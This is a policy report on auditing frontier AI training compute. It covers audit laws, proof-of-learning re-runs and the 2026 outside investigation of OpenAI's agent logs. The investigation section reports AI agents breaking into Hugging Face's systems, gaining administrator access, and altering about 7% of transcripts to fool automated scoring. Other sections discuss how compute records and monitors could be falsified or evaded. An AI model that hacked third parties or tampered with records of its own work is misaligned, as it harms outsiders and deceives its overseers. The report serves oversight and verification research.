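| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary |
| **Selection** | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses from licensed bodies | Company chooses |
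| **Pay** | Developer; can't depend on results | Developer; can't depend on results | Developer, under conflict rules still to be written | Company; no published terms |
| **Access** | Materials reasonably necessary; limits on notes and copies | Adds staff and systems; same limits | Adds staff and systems; limits narrowly tailored and reported | Undefined |
| **Publication** | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | The same, and the Under Secretary gets each report directly | Undefined |
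| **Oversight of the auditor** | None | None | Licence, which the Under Secretary can revoke | None announced |

Under every scheme in the table, the company being audited chooses its own auditor. None of the schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund, although the Gujarat trial did both.

### The argument over who should audit

Supporters of the Illinois law mostly defend the principle of acting early. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, describes it as putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told reporters that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than bans, according to the Daily Herald. However, governments made air travel safer partly by using their own inspectors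 and licensing the people who sign off aircraft, and the Illinois Act does neither.

Lawyers who advise companies on these rules see the audit as the main novelty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from relying on developers' own accounts to independent verification. That is accurate for safety procedures, but for compute Illinois still relies on developers and doesn't require them to report the figure in writing.

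The sharpest criticism of the White House accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" in the deal, and the article's summary includes the question of who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the government let only accredited firms do the work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

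Both have an obvious commercial interest, but the evidence from Gujarat's cut-price audits supports them on this point. Their interest matters more for the content of the rules. Established firms might prefer standards based on the certificates they already sell, and those standards wouldn't necessarily involve counting chips.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would prefer a competitive market of verifiers who improve their methods and answer for real-world outcomes. The argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, where the best test in January may be useless by June. It's much less persuasive for compute, since multiplying chips by time, speed and utilisation will still work next year.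 Competition also has a drawback when developers choose their own verifiers, because they may favour the one that asks the fewest questions. Licensing would limit that if the Under Secretary were willing to revoke licences.

Others doubt that auditors are the right answer. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, Duball reports. On that view, a bill that gives verifiers near-complete immunity removes one of the pressures that would make their work useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight, a fair question about any arrangement in which the developer sets the terms of access.

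Trump objected on practical grounds, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is a problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe, but an auditor who counts operations can do most of the work without understanding what the model learned. The auditor needs to know which models a developer trained, on how many chips and for how long.

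### Adding compute to the Illinois audit

Illinois could add compute to its audit with a short amendment to section 10 requiring each transparency report to state the model's total compute. The auditor already checks everything in that section, so it would have to check the figure too. The access clause would cover the logs and invoices behind the figure, and a developer that left it out would face the existing penalties. The legislature would also need to specify which activities count toward the total and how large an error is acceptable.

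This wouldn't catch a developer that wrongly claims to be below the threshold. To catch one, the law could base the duty to file a compute figure on hardware. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.15 × 10^22 in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would need at least 3,200 such chips for a full year, or half as many if they ran in 8-bit format at twice the speed. A developer that owned or rented more than about 1,600 chips would have to file a figure whatever it said about its models, and chip suppliers and cloud companies could confirm the count. The rule would cover many companies that never train a frontier model, so most of them should probably file a one-page statement and be checked only occasionally.

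A federal law could undo such an amendment. The Illinois Act requires the state agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with the state law to that extent. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Illinois designated it, a developer might argue that a federal audit with no compute check was enough. The Illinois legislature could prevent this by making an equivalent compute check a condition of designation.

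## Outside investigators with OpenAI's logs in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read its internal records of the agents' actions. The researchers studied behaviour rather than compute, but their report describes in unusual detail what happens when outsiders work through a frontier developer's logs.

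### What OpenAI and the researchers agreed

Two of the three researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

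OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded related behaviour during training from May onwards, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. They couldn't question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

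METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers kept the right to describe the terms of the work, and their report opens with a statement on whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

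### Testing whether the records were complete

By the end of their first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they used the message board as a second record. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 turned up in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

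OpenAI then used a simpler rule, selecting agents that had used the message board, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time the researchers could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. Many transcripts still had short gaps, so METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

A compute auditor who asks only for "the logs of the training run" would be in much the same position as the researchers with the first 285 transcripts. The logs could all be genuine and still omit most of the relevant activity. The auditor needs a second record to draw samples from, such as the list of chips and the calendar.

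An audit of compute would need a larger sample. With one miss in a sample of 100, the researchers could be 95% confident only that agents outside their set sent no more than about 5% of the messages. That is good enough for describing how the agents behaved, but in the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, 5% of a year's chip-hours would be enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Both records also came from OpenAI, so matching them couldn't prove that OpenAI had handed over everything. Hugging Face provided one useful outside check when it reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

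The records also lacked exact times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. In their tests, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, but the worst was about nine hours off. An auditor comparing job logs with a power meter would need more accurate times, which the developer would have to record during the run.

### Relying on the developer's AI to read its logs

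Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three researchers could read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked its work and found serious errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They expect that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a strange choice of assistant, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't see it lie in its analysis, but said they couldn't rule that out.

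Compute audits should depend less on AI, because an ordinary program can add up chip-hours and the auditor can check it on a small sample. AI would be more useful for judging what thousands of jobs labelled "research" were really doing. The auditor could do this with an openly available model on its own computer inside the data centre, to avoid relying on the developer's model or sending the developer's secrets to a rival.

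### When the log is wrong and nobody lied

The agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so that parts of the record showed false results. They seem to have been trying to fool the test's automated scoring rather than people. The alterations the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but there may be subtler ones they missed.

The researchers learned of the alterations only during the third visit, when they had the larger set of transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the researchers would probably have treated the transcripts as sound.

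There is no sign that OpenAI tampered with anything. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to contradict this. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. A company can therefore hand over a false log in good faith.

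This is a problem for any regime that relies on executives' fear of signing a false statement. Suppose a developer's AI agents used seven million chip-hours for extra reinforcement learning on the model in the constructed audit, and the job log recorded the work as testing. At the same speed and utilisation, that would add 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the true total to just over 5.1 × 10^25, above a cap of 5 × 10^25. The executives could still honestly declare 4.1 × 10^25. The threat of prosecution would do little to prevent the false declaration, because nobody who signed it would know about the extra training.

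That example is invented, and the investigation found no evidence that agents had changed records of chips or hours. Transcripts differ from scheduler logs, so the 7% figure doesn't indicate how often compute logs are wrong. But according to METR, the agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that many of them shared, so auditors should take seriously the possibility that agents could change compute records.

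An auditor would normally ask which employees can edit the job log, but should now also ask which software accounts can, and whether any AI agent can write to the record of its own work. Tamper-evident records would expose later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. To catch those, the auditor needs to compare the log with a record the agents can't alter, such as a power company's meter readings.

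### Arguments about independence

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the investigation as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved. They note that three people carried out the only external investigation of the breach, working for six days in OpenAI's offices on questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact the result. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

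Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects secrecy as an excuse for limited access. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she notes that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good argument against refusing all access, but it doesn't settle which records an auditor may copy or publish.

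The investigators stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as forthcoming. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they identified gaps. Greenblatt (2026) calls giving investigators transcripts and access to staff an "excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis. It has defended redactions as necessary to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

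The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Refusing payment didn't remove that pressure, because OpenAI still controlled access.

The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, so the work wasn't just public relations. But OpenAI had a large say in what the researchers could examine, which a compute auditor couldn't accept. If the developer chose which dates the auditor examined, it could leave out the month in which it ran an undeclared job.

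The work also differed from an attestation because OpenAI made no formal declaration for the researchers to test. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and their remit didn't include confirming it. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI safety was premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. A declaration of training compute would be such a claim, so its auditor's job would be much better defined.

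### How terms changed in the autumn

Later agreements gave evaluators somewhat more freedom. Anthropic could redact or veto a review published in October, though it did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). By November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

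OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Both companies had publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence, but in difficult negotiations they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One source said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap would be even greater in a compute audit, because the auditor has to check the commercially sensitive figure itself.

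### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much auditors gain from more access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to perform an audit task. They varied how much of the audited model's internal workings the probe could access, how many of the model's responses it could use, and how large the probe was. The probe's size represents the auditor's computing power, not the compute used to train the audited model. They ran each combination 64 times.

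The most useful resource depended on the task. For the second and third tasks in the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More responses and a larger probe helped most; seeing the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
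| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | About 0.50 from the prediction alone, however many responses the probe had; internal access helped most |
| Detect lies by language models | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without internal layers; 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one internal layer |

The first task concerns averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. In the second task, the false response is a real response to another input and looks plausible by itself, so the auditor can't detect the swap by collecting more responses of the same kind.

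The lie-detection probe scored 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, and adding more layers helped little. But probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor's tool trained to recognise one way of disguising a training run might likewise be less accurate on others.

The experiments tested audits of model behaviour, mostly on very small models. Goyal and colleagues leave documents and logs to later work, so their results don't show which files a compute auditor should request. The second task is still a useful warning, because a false job label can also look plausible in isolation.

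The paper's idea of an exchange rate between resources is also worth testing on compute audits. A developer that didn't want to share performance logs might offer more invoices and power bills instead. In the constructed audit, that would be a poor exchange, because the invoice left a threefold range for the total and a second copy from the cloud provider wouldn't narrow it. But if the developer had used two providers, the auditor would need invoices from both to find all the chips. An auditor should therefore specify what each record has to establish before accepting a substitute.

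### Terms for an auditor of compute and data

The law or a standard contract that the authority approves should set the terms of access, so that the developer can't bargain over them for each audit. Above all, the auditor needs to choose its own evidence. It should get complete lists of the developer's chips, clusters, jobs and datasets, with read-only access to the systems that hold them. If a job leads to an affiliate's data centre or to a checkpoint from before the declared period, the auditor should be able to follow it.

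The developer should have to preserve the raw records until the authority releases them. For a training run, these would include scheduler logs, performance counters, training configurations, checkpoints and dataset manifests. The developer should also report lost or corrupted logs as soon as it notices them, so that the auditor knows about the gaps.

The contract should let a compute auditor stay until the unexplained chip-hours fall below a limit set by the authority, or until the auditor concludes that it can't certify the declaration. A fixed number of days would be a mistake. The outside investigators at OpenAI didn't get a nearly complete set of transcripts until their third visit, which happened only because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

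The auditor should be able to privately interview any engineer involved in the run. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators included having the developer's employees observe them at work. That may be reasonable when an evaluator is handling sensitive files, but an engineer is less likely to mention an unrecorded cluster if a colleague is listening.

### Protecting trade secrets

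Developers have reason to worry about leaks, because a rival could learn a lot from how long a model trained, how efficiently its chips ran and where its data came from. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish.

The easiest solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The raw logs and the auditor's working papers could stay in a sealed store at the developer's site, though the Illinois law doesn't require this. The authority would receive the full figures and could open the store if it doubted the report. The public might learn only whether the run was below the cap and whether the auditor had certified the declaration.

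For training data, the auditor could tell the authority which suppliers' documents it had sampled, while the public version gave only broad categories such as books or websites. Even the authority wouldn't normally need copies of the documents, since hashes would be enough to identify the files later.

Auditors also have to secure their own systems. Attackers stole an access key for public AI models from METR in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. A compute auditor that stored several developers' chip counts on its servers would be a more attractive target, which is another reason to leave the raw logs on site.

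METR's internal confidentiality rules would be a sensible starting point for auditors. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule to whole firms would seriously hamper compute audits. With three accredited firms and three developers, each firm would be tied to one developer, leaving none to carry out back-checks. A better rule would restrict individual auditors and require a waiting period before they audit a rival.

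Finally, the contract could let the developer propose redactions to the public version, but it should give the authority the final decision, to be made within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. The auditor should be free to disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusion depended on that material. The authority's copy should have no redactions. If the developer withholds a record from the auditor, the auditor should name that record in its report and refuse to certify any figure that depends on it.

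## Assurance levels and re-running parts of training

Most people who rely on an auditor's certificate will never see the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how strongly that evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. The levels range from a few weeks of testing to continuous checks meant to catch a developer that is actively lying. The upper two depend on technology still in development, including ways for a verifier to repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run.

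### The four levels

| Level | Evidence about compute | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The developer's statements about training | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
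| AAL-3, high | Compute accounting with cryptographic provenance | There were no undisclosed runs above the agreed threshold | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | The developer kept to the agreed compute cap, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Cryptographic provenance means that records carry hashes or digital signatures, which show who made them and whether anyone has changed them. In hardware attestation, the chips sign statements about what they are running. Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. The last two dates are based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

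Only the last two conclusions in the table would help an authority that had received a training run declaration. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the developer says about training, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. The label "limited assurance" could also mislead anyone used to accounting, where it means a lighter test of the same claim. An AAL-1 auditor mainly tests how a model behaves and hardly tests the claims about its training.

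At AAL-2, an auditor could compare the allocation records with the declaration and would probably notice careless mistakes. The auditor would still have to assume that the records it sampled were typical and that the developer wasn't deceiving it, so it couldn't rule out an undeclared run.

AAL-3 should reveal most concealment, including large undeclared runs, if the compute accounting is good enough. It can miss monitoring equipment that the developer has compromised, or collusion among several parties. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion, a flaw in the cryptographic tools, or chips tampered with before delivery.

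These levels cover much more than compute, including computer security, safety culture and decisions about releasing models. An authority that wanted only a certified compute figure could require the compute evidence from AAL-3 without the rest, which would probably cost less. It could also start with the invoices, logs and power bills from the constructed audit, since those need no new technology.

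### What evaluators have tried since

By that timetable, audits at AAL-2 should have been possible by the middle of 2026. The closest thing to one in the first half of the year was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR assessed companies instead of individual products. The participants decided which non-public information could appear in the report.

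In October, METR began working inside Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access. OpenAI's pilot followed in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

As announced, none of these projects will certify a compute total. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR sample checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A verifier would need similar checkpoints to repeat part of the run, but METR will use the ones it samples to look for behaviour OpenAI didn't intend.

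Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs outside auditors to verify such reports. Otherwise a developer could move prohibited work to chips that nobody monitors.

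One term in the OpenAI pilot would not suit a compute audit. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. If an engineer mentioned a cluster missing from the declaration, a compute auditor would need to be free to tell the authority immediately, even if it couldn't include the information in the public report.

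More direct tests may come from AVERI, a non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits but says the institute doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. AVERI doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

### How many people could do the work

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of people qualified to audit training compute. The nearest figure, a few hundred people at specialised evaluation bodies, mostly covers people who test how models behave. Frontier Model Forum (2025), from the large developers' industry body, describes the field as young, with few outside organisations.

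Apollo's pilot gives a rough idea of how many auditors a compute law would need. The pilot took six people four months, or two person-years. If each compute audit took as much work and developers declared 36 runs a year, the audits would occupy 72 people full time, or up to 144 if a second team back-checked every run.

Finding 144 suitable people could still be difficult. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members understand. For a large training run, the team would need people who have operated clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Many of them work for developers or cloud companies, and may own shares in the company they would audit.

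Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let specialists who hold them work on narrower tasks if they disclose them. They also suggest training academic researchers. This is sensible for checking hashes or re-running code, although few academics have worked on clusters of that size.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If half of the combined $2 billion went to staff at $400,000 a year each, it would pay for 500 people for five years. But the planned work is testing models and their safeguards, and Anthropic, itself a developer, would provide half the money. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

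### How a verifier repeats part of a run

Training is a long series of small updates. Each update depends on the model's current parameters, the next batch of data and the code, so anyone who has all three can repeat a stretch of training and check whether they get the same result. Researchers first developed this idea, called proof-of-learning, to let someone prove that they had trained a model.

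Two papers from 2023 applied it to AI regulation. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's parameters and that developers keep enough records to explain those snapshots to inspectors. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for ways to prove which data a model was trained on. One of their tests relies on a model being briefly better at predicting data it has just learned from, so a verifier doesn't have to repeat the training to check whether a batch was used.

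In the constructed audit, suppose the 60-day run consisted of a million updates. The check could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sends the authority hashes of its data, code and settings. These include the random seeds, the starting values for any random choices the software makes.
2. After every 100 updates, it saves a checkpoint and hashes it. This divides the run into 10,000 segments of about 8.6 minutes each.
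3. Every day, it combines the new hashes into a single hash and sends that to the authority.
4. The authority then picks some of that day's segments at random.
5. For each one, the auditor gets the starting checkpoint and the data, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the 100 updates and compares the resulting parameters with the developer's.

The daily hash comes from a Merkle tree. The software hashes the checkpoint hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. Changing any checkpoint would change the final hash. With about 167 segments a day, the developer can prove that a particular checkpoint was in the set by revealing only eight other hashes.

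*SciCheck* (2026) uses much the same procedure to let one scientist check another's training run. It picks the segments using a random value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next entry on a public blockchain, so nobody can predict which ones will be chosen. The scientist who did the training then keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others.

Drawing segments daily saves a lot of storage because the developer can delete the checkpoints that aren't needed for the segments drawn. To resume training from a checkpoint, the auditor needs the parameters and the running averages that the software keeps for each one. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the example model takes up 5.6 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would need 56 petabytes. If the authority drew five segments a day, the developer would end up storing about 2 petabytes.

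*SciCheck* makes its commitments after each complete pass through the training data. A frontier run might go through its data only once or twice, so a daily commitment would suit it better.

In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints only after training ends. This stops the developer from changing them once it knows which ones the verifier has picked, but not from rewriting the record before it commits. Daily commitments would also help enforce a moratorium, because a failed check could halt a prohibited run before the developer had a finished model.

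### What a matching re-run establishes

Proof-of-learning shows that a developer did at least a certain amount of work, but enforcing a compute cap requires checking whether the developer did more than it declared. Re-running segments can still help, because the committed records must cover the whole path from random parameters to the finished model. If the path is complete and the segments reproduce, the declared operations were enough to make the model, and there is no sign of extra training in between.

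The auditor therefore has to check the first and last checkpoints. If the first contained parameters from an earlier run instead of random ones, that run's compute might belong in the total. The last has to be the model the developer actually uses.

Re-running won't reveal work that never became part of the path. In the constructed example, neither the abandoned attempt nor the teacher model's training would appear, even if every segment matched perfectly. Re-running therefore suits the European Commission's narrow count better than the broad one that Casper and colleagues favour.

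Reinforcement learning is also hard to verify this way, because the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The verifier could accept the recorded attempts and repeat only the learning, but this might leave most of the compute unchecked, as it would for AlphaGo Zero. Repeating the attempts too would require recreating every random choice and every response from outside software.

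### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a share f of the segments is false, meaning that the declared data and code would not lead from the starting checkpoint to the final one. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, so k choices all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of re-running at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 5% are false, 59 re-runs give the same chance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) derives a limit of the same form for a related check, in which the verifier samples individual values from the final checkpoint. That limit includes a tiny allowance for the chance that someone breaks the cryptography.

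The number of re-runs doesn't depend on segment length, so short segments are much cheaper to re-run. With 10,000 segments, 300 re-runs repeat 3% of the constructed run, or 864,000 chip-hours, which costs about $1.7 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. With hour-long segments, there would be only 1,440, so 300 re-runs would repeat 21% of the run and cost $12 million. But shorter segments require more frequent checkpoints, which slow down training.

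The formula assumes that the developer commits to every segment before the draw and cannot predict or influence it, and that every segment has the same chance of selection. It also treats each draw as independent, although an auditor who never picks the same segment twice would do slightly better.

It also assumes that the comparison is never wrong. If a re-run detects only 80% of false segments, the chance of catching the 1% case falls from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem. If an honest segment fails 0.5% of the time, an honest developer has a 78% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The auditor therefore needs a way to investigate failures before it accuses anyone.

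The most important assumption is the value of f, the fraction of segments with false records. Random sampling would very likely catch a developer that understated its compute by spreading false records across the whole run, but it is unlikely to catch a violation confined to a few segments. If one segment in 10,000 is false (f = 0.01%), 300 re-runs would find it only 3% of the time. The auditor should therefore also re-run any segment in which the parameters changed by an unusual amount.

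That would help with checking compute, but less with finding prohibited data. Each segment in the example contains 1.73 billion tokens, enough for about 1.7 million documents of average length, so prohibited documents among them might not change the parameters noticeably more than usual. Searching the committed dataset would still be a better way to find them, and re-running would then help show that the developer trained on that dataset.

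### Noise, cost and secrecy

Two runs of the same training segment can give slightly different results even if nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. Thousands of chips working together don't always finish in the same order, and the rounding differences can grow with each update.

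*SciCheck* allows for this by comparing the gap between the two results with the distance the parameters moved during the segment. If they moved by 100 units and the re-run ended 2 units from the developer's result, the discrepancy would be 2%. The auditor then has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept, because raising the limit to avoid failing honest developers also leaves more room for small undeclared changes.

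Using the same kind of chips in the same arrangement should reduce the noise. For the constructed run, the auditor would need to borrow 20,000 chips for about 43 hours. The obvious source is the developer's own data centre, but then the developer's hardware and software could influence the check. An auditor with 1,000 chips of its own would need at least 36 days and would probably have to accept more noise. A reasonable compromise would be to run most segments on the developer's cluster and repeat some of them on independent machines.

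Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. To repeat even one segment, the auditor needs the code, the parameters and some of the data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The simplest solution is to keep everything on site, in the physically secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose.

More advanced methods would hide the secrets from the auditor altogether. Brundage and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used a protected area inside Nvidia chips to run evaluations without exposing either side's confidential material. The test involved only small models that weren't in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it, would be even better, but it currently takes too much computing to be practical for frontier models.

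Researchers are working on repeated computation, protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and sensors. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss them.

### Runs that nobody committed to

Re-running parts of training cannot detect a training run for which the developer never submitted any hashes. Auditors need compute accounting to find such runs. It leaves some computing unexplained, though some newer techniques could reduce that share.

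Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. He then fitted a statistical model to the current from permitted activities, here idling and running a finished model, and used it to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

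That result is impressive, but the method would be harder to use across a whole fleet. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An auditor could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. A bigger problem is that the method was designed to distinguish training from other work, and the constructed fleet's research category includes plenty of legal training. The experiment didn't test whether measuring the current could distinguish legal training from an illegal run.

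*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using a device that neither side has to take on trust. A verifier could later compare the recordings with the declared work. This should make it harder to invent a job afterwards, but the design is still schematic.

Shavit's snapshots would help inspectors find undeclared runs. If chips saved hashes of the parameters in their memory, an inspector could choose chips at random and ask the developer which declared run each hash belonged to. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a secret run on 5,000 would occupy 5% of them, so checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the secret run. The developer would have to be unable to interfere with the snapshots, which makes this a form of hardware attestation.

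*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that ruling out large training runs will probably get harder. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and developers can combine smaller clusters in different places. An authority would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres to keep the same level of confidence.

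### Signed statements from the chips

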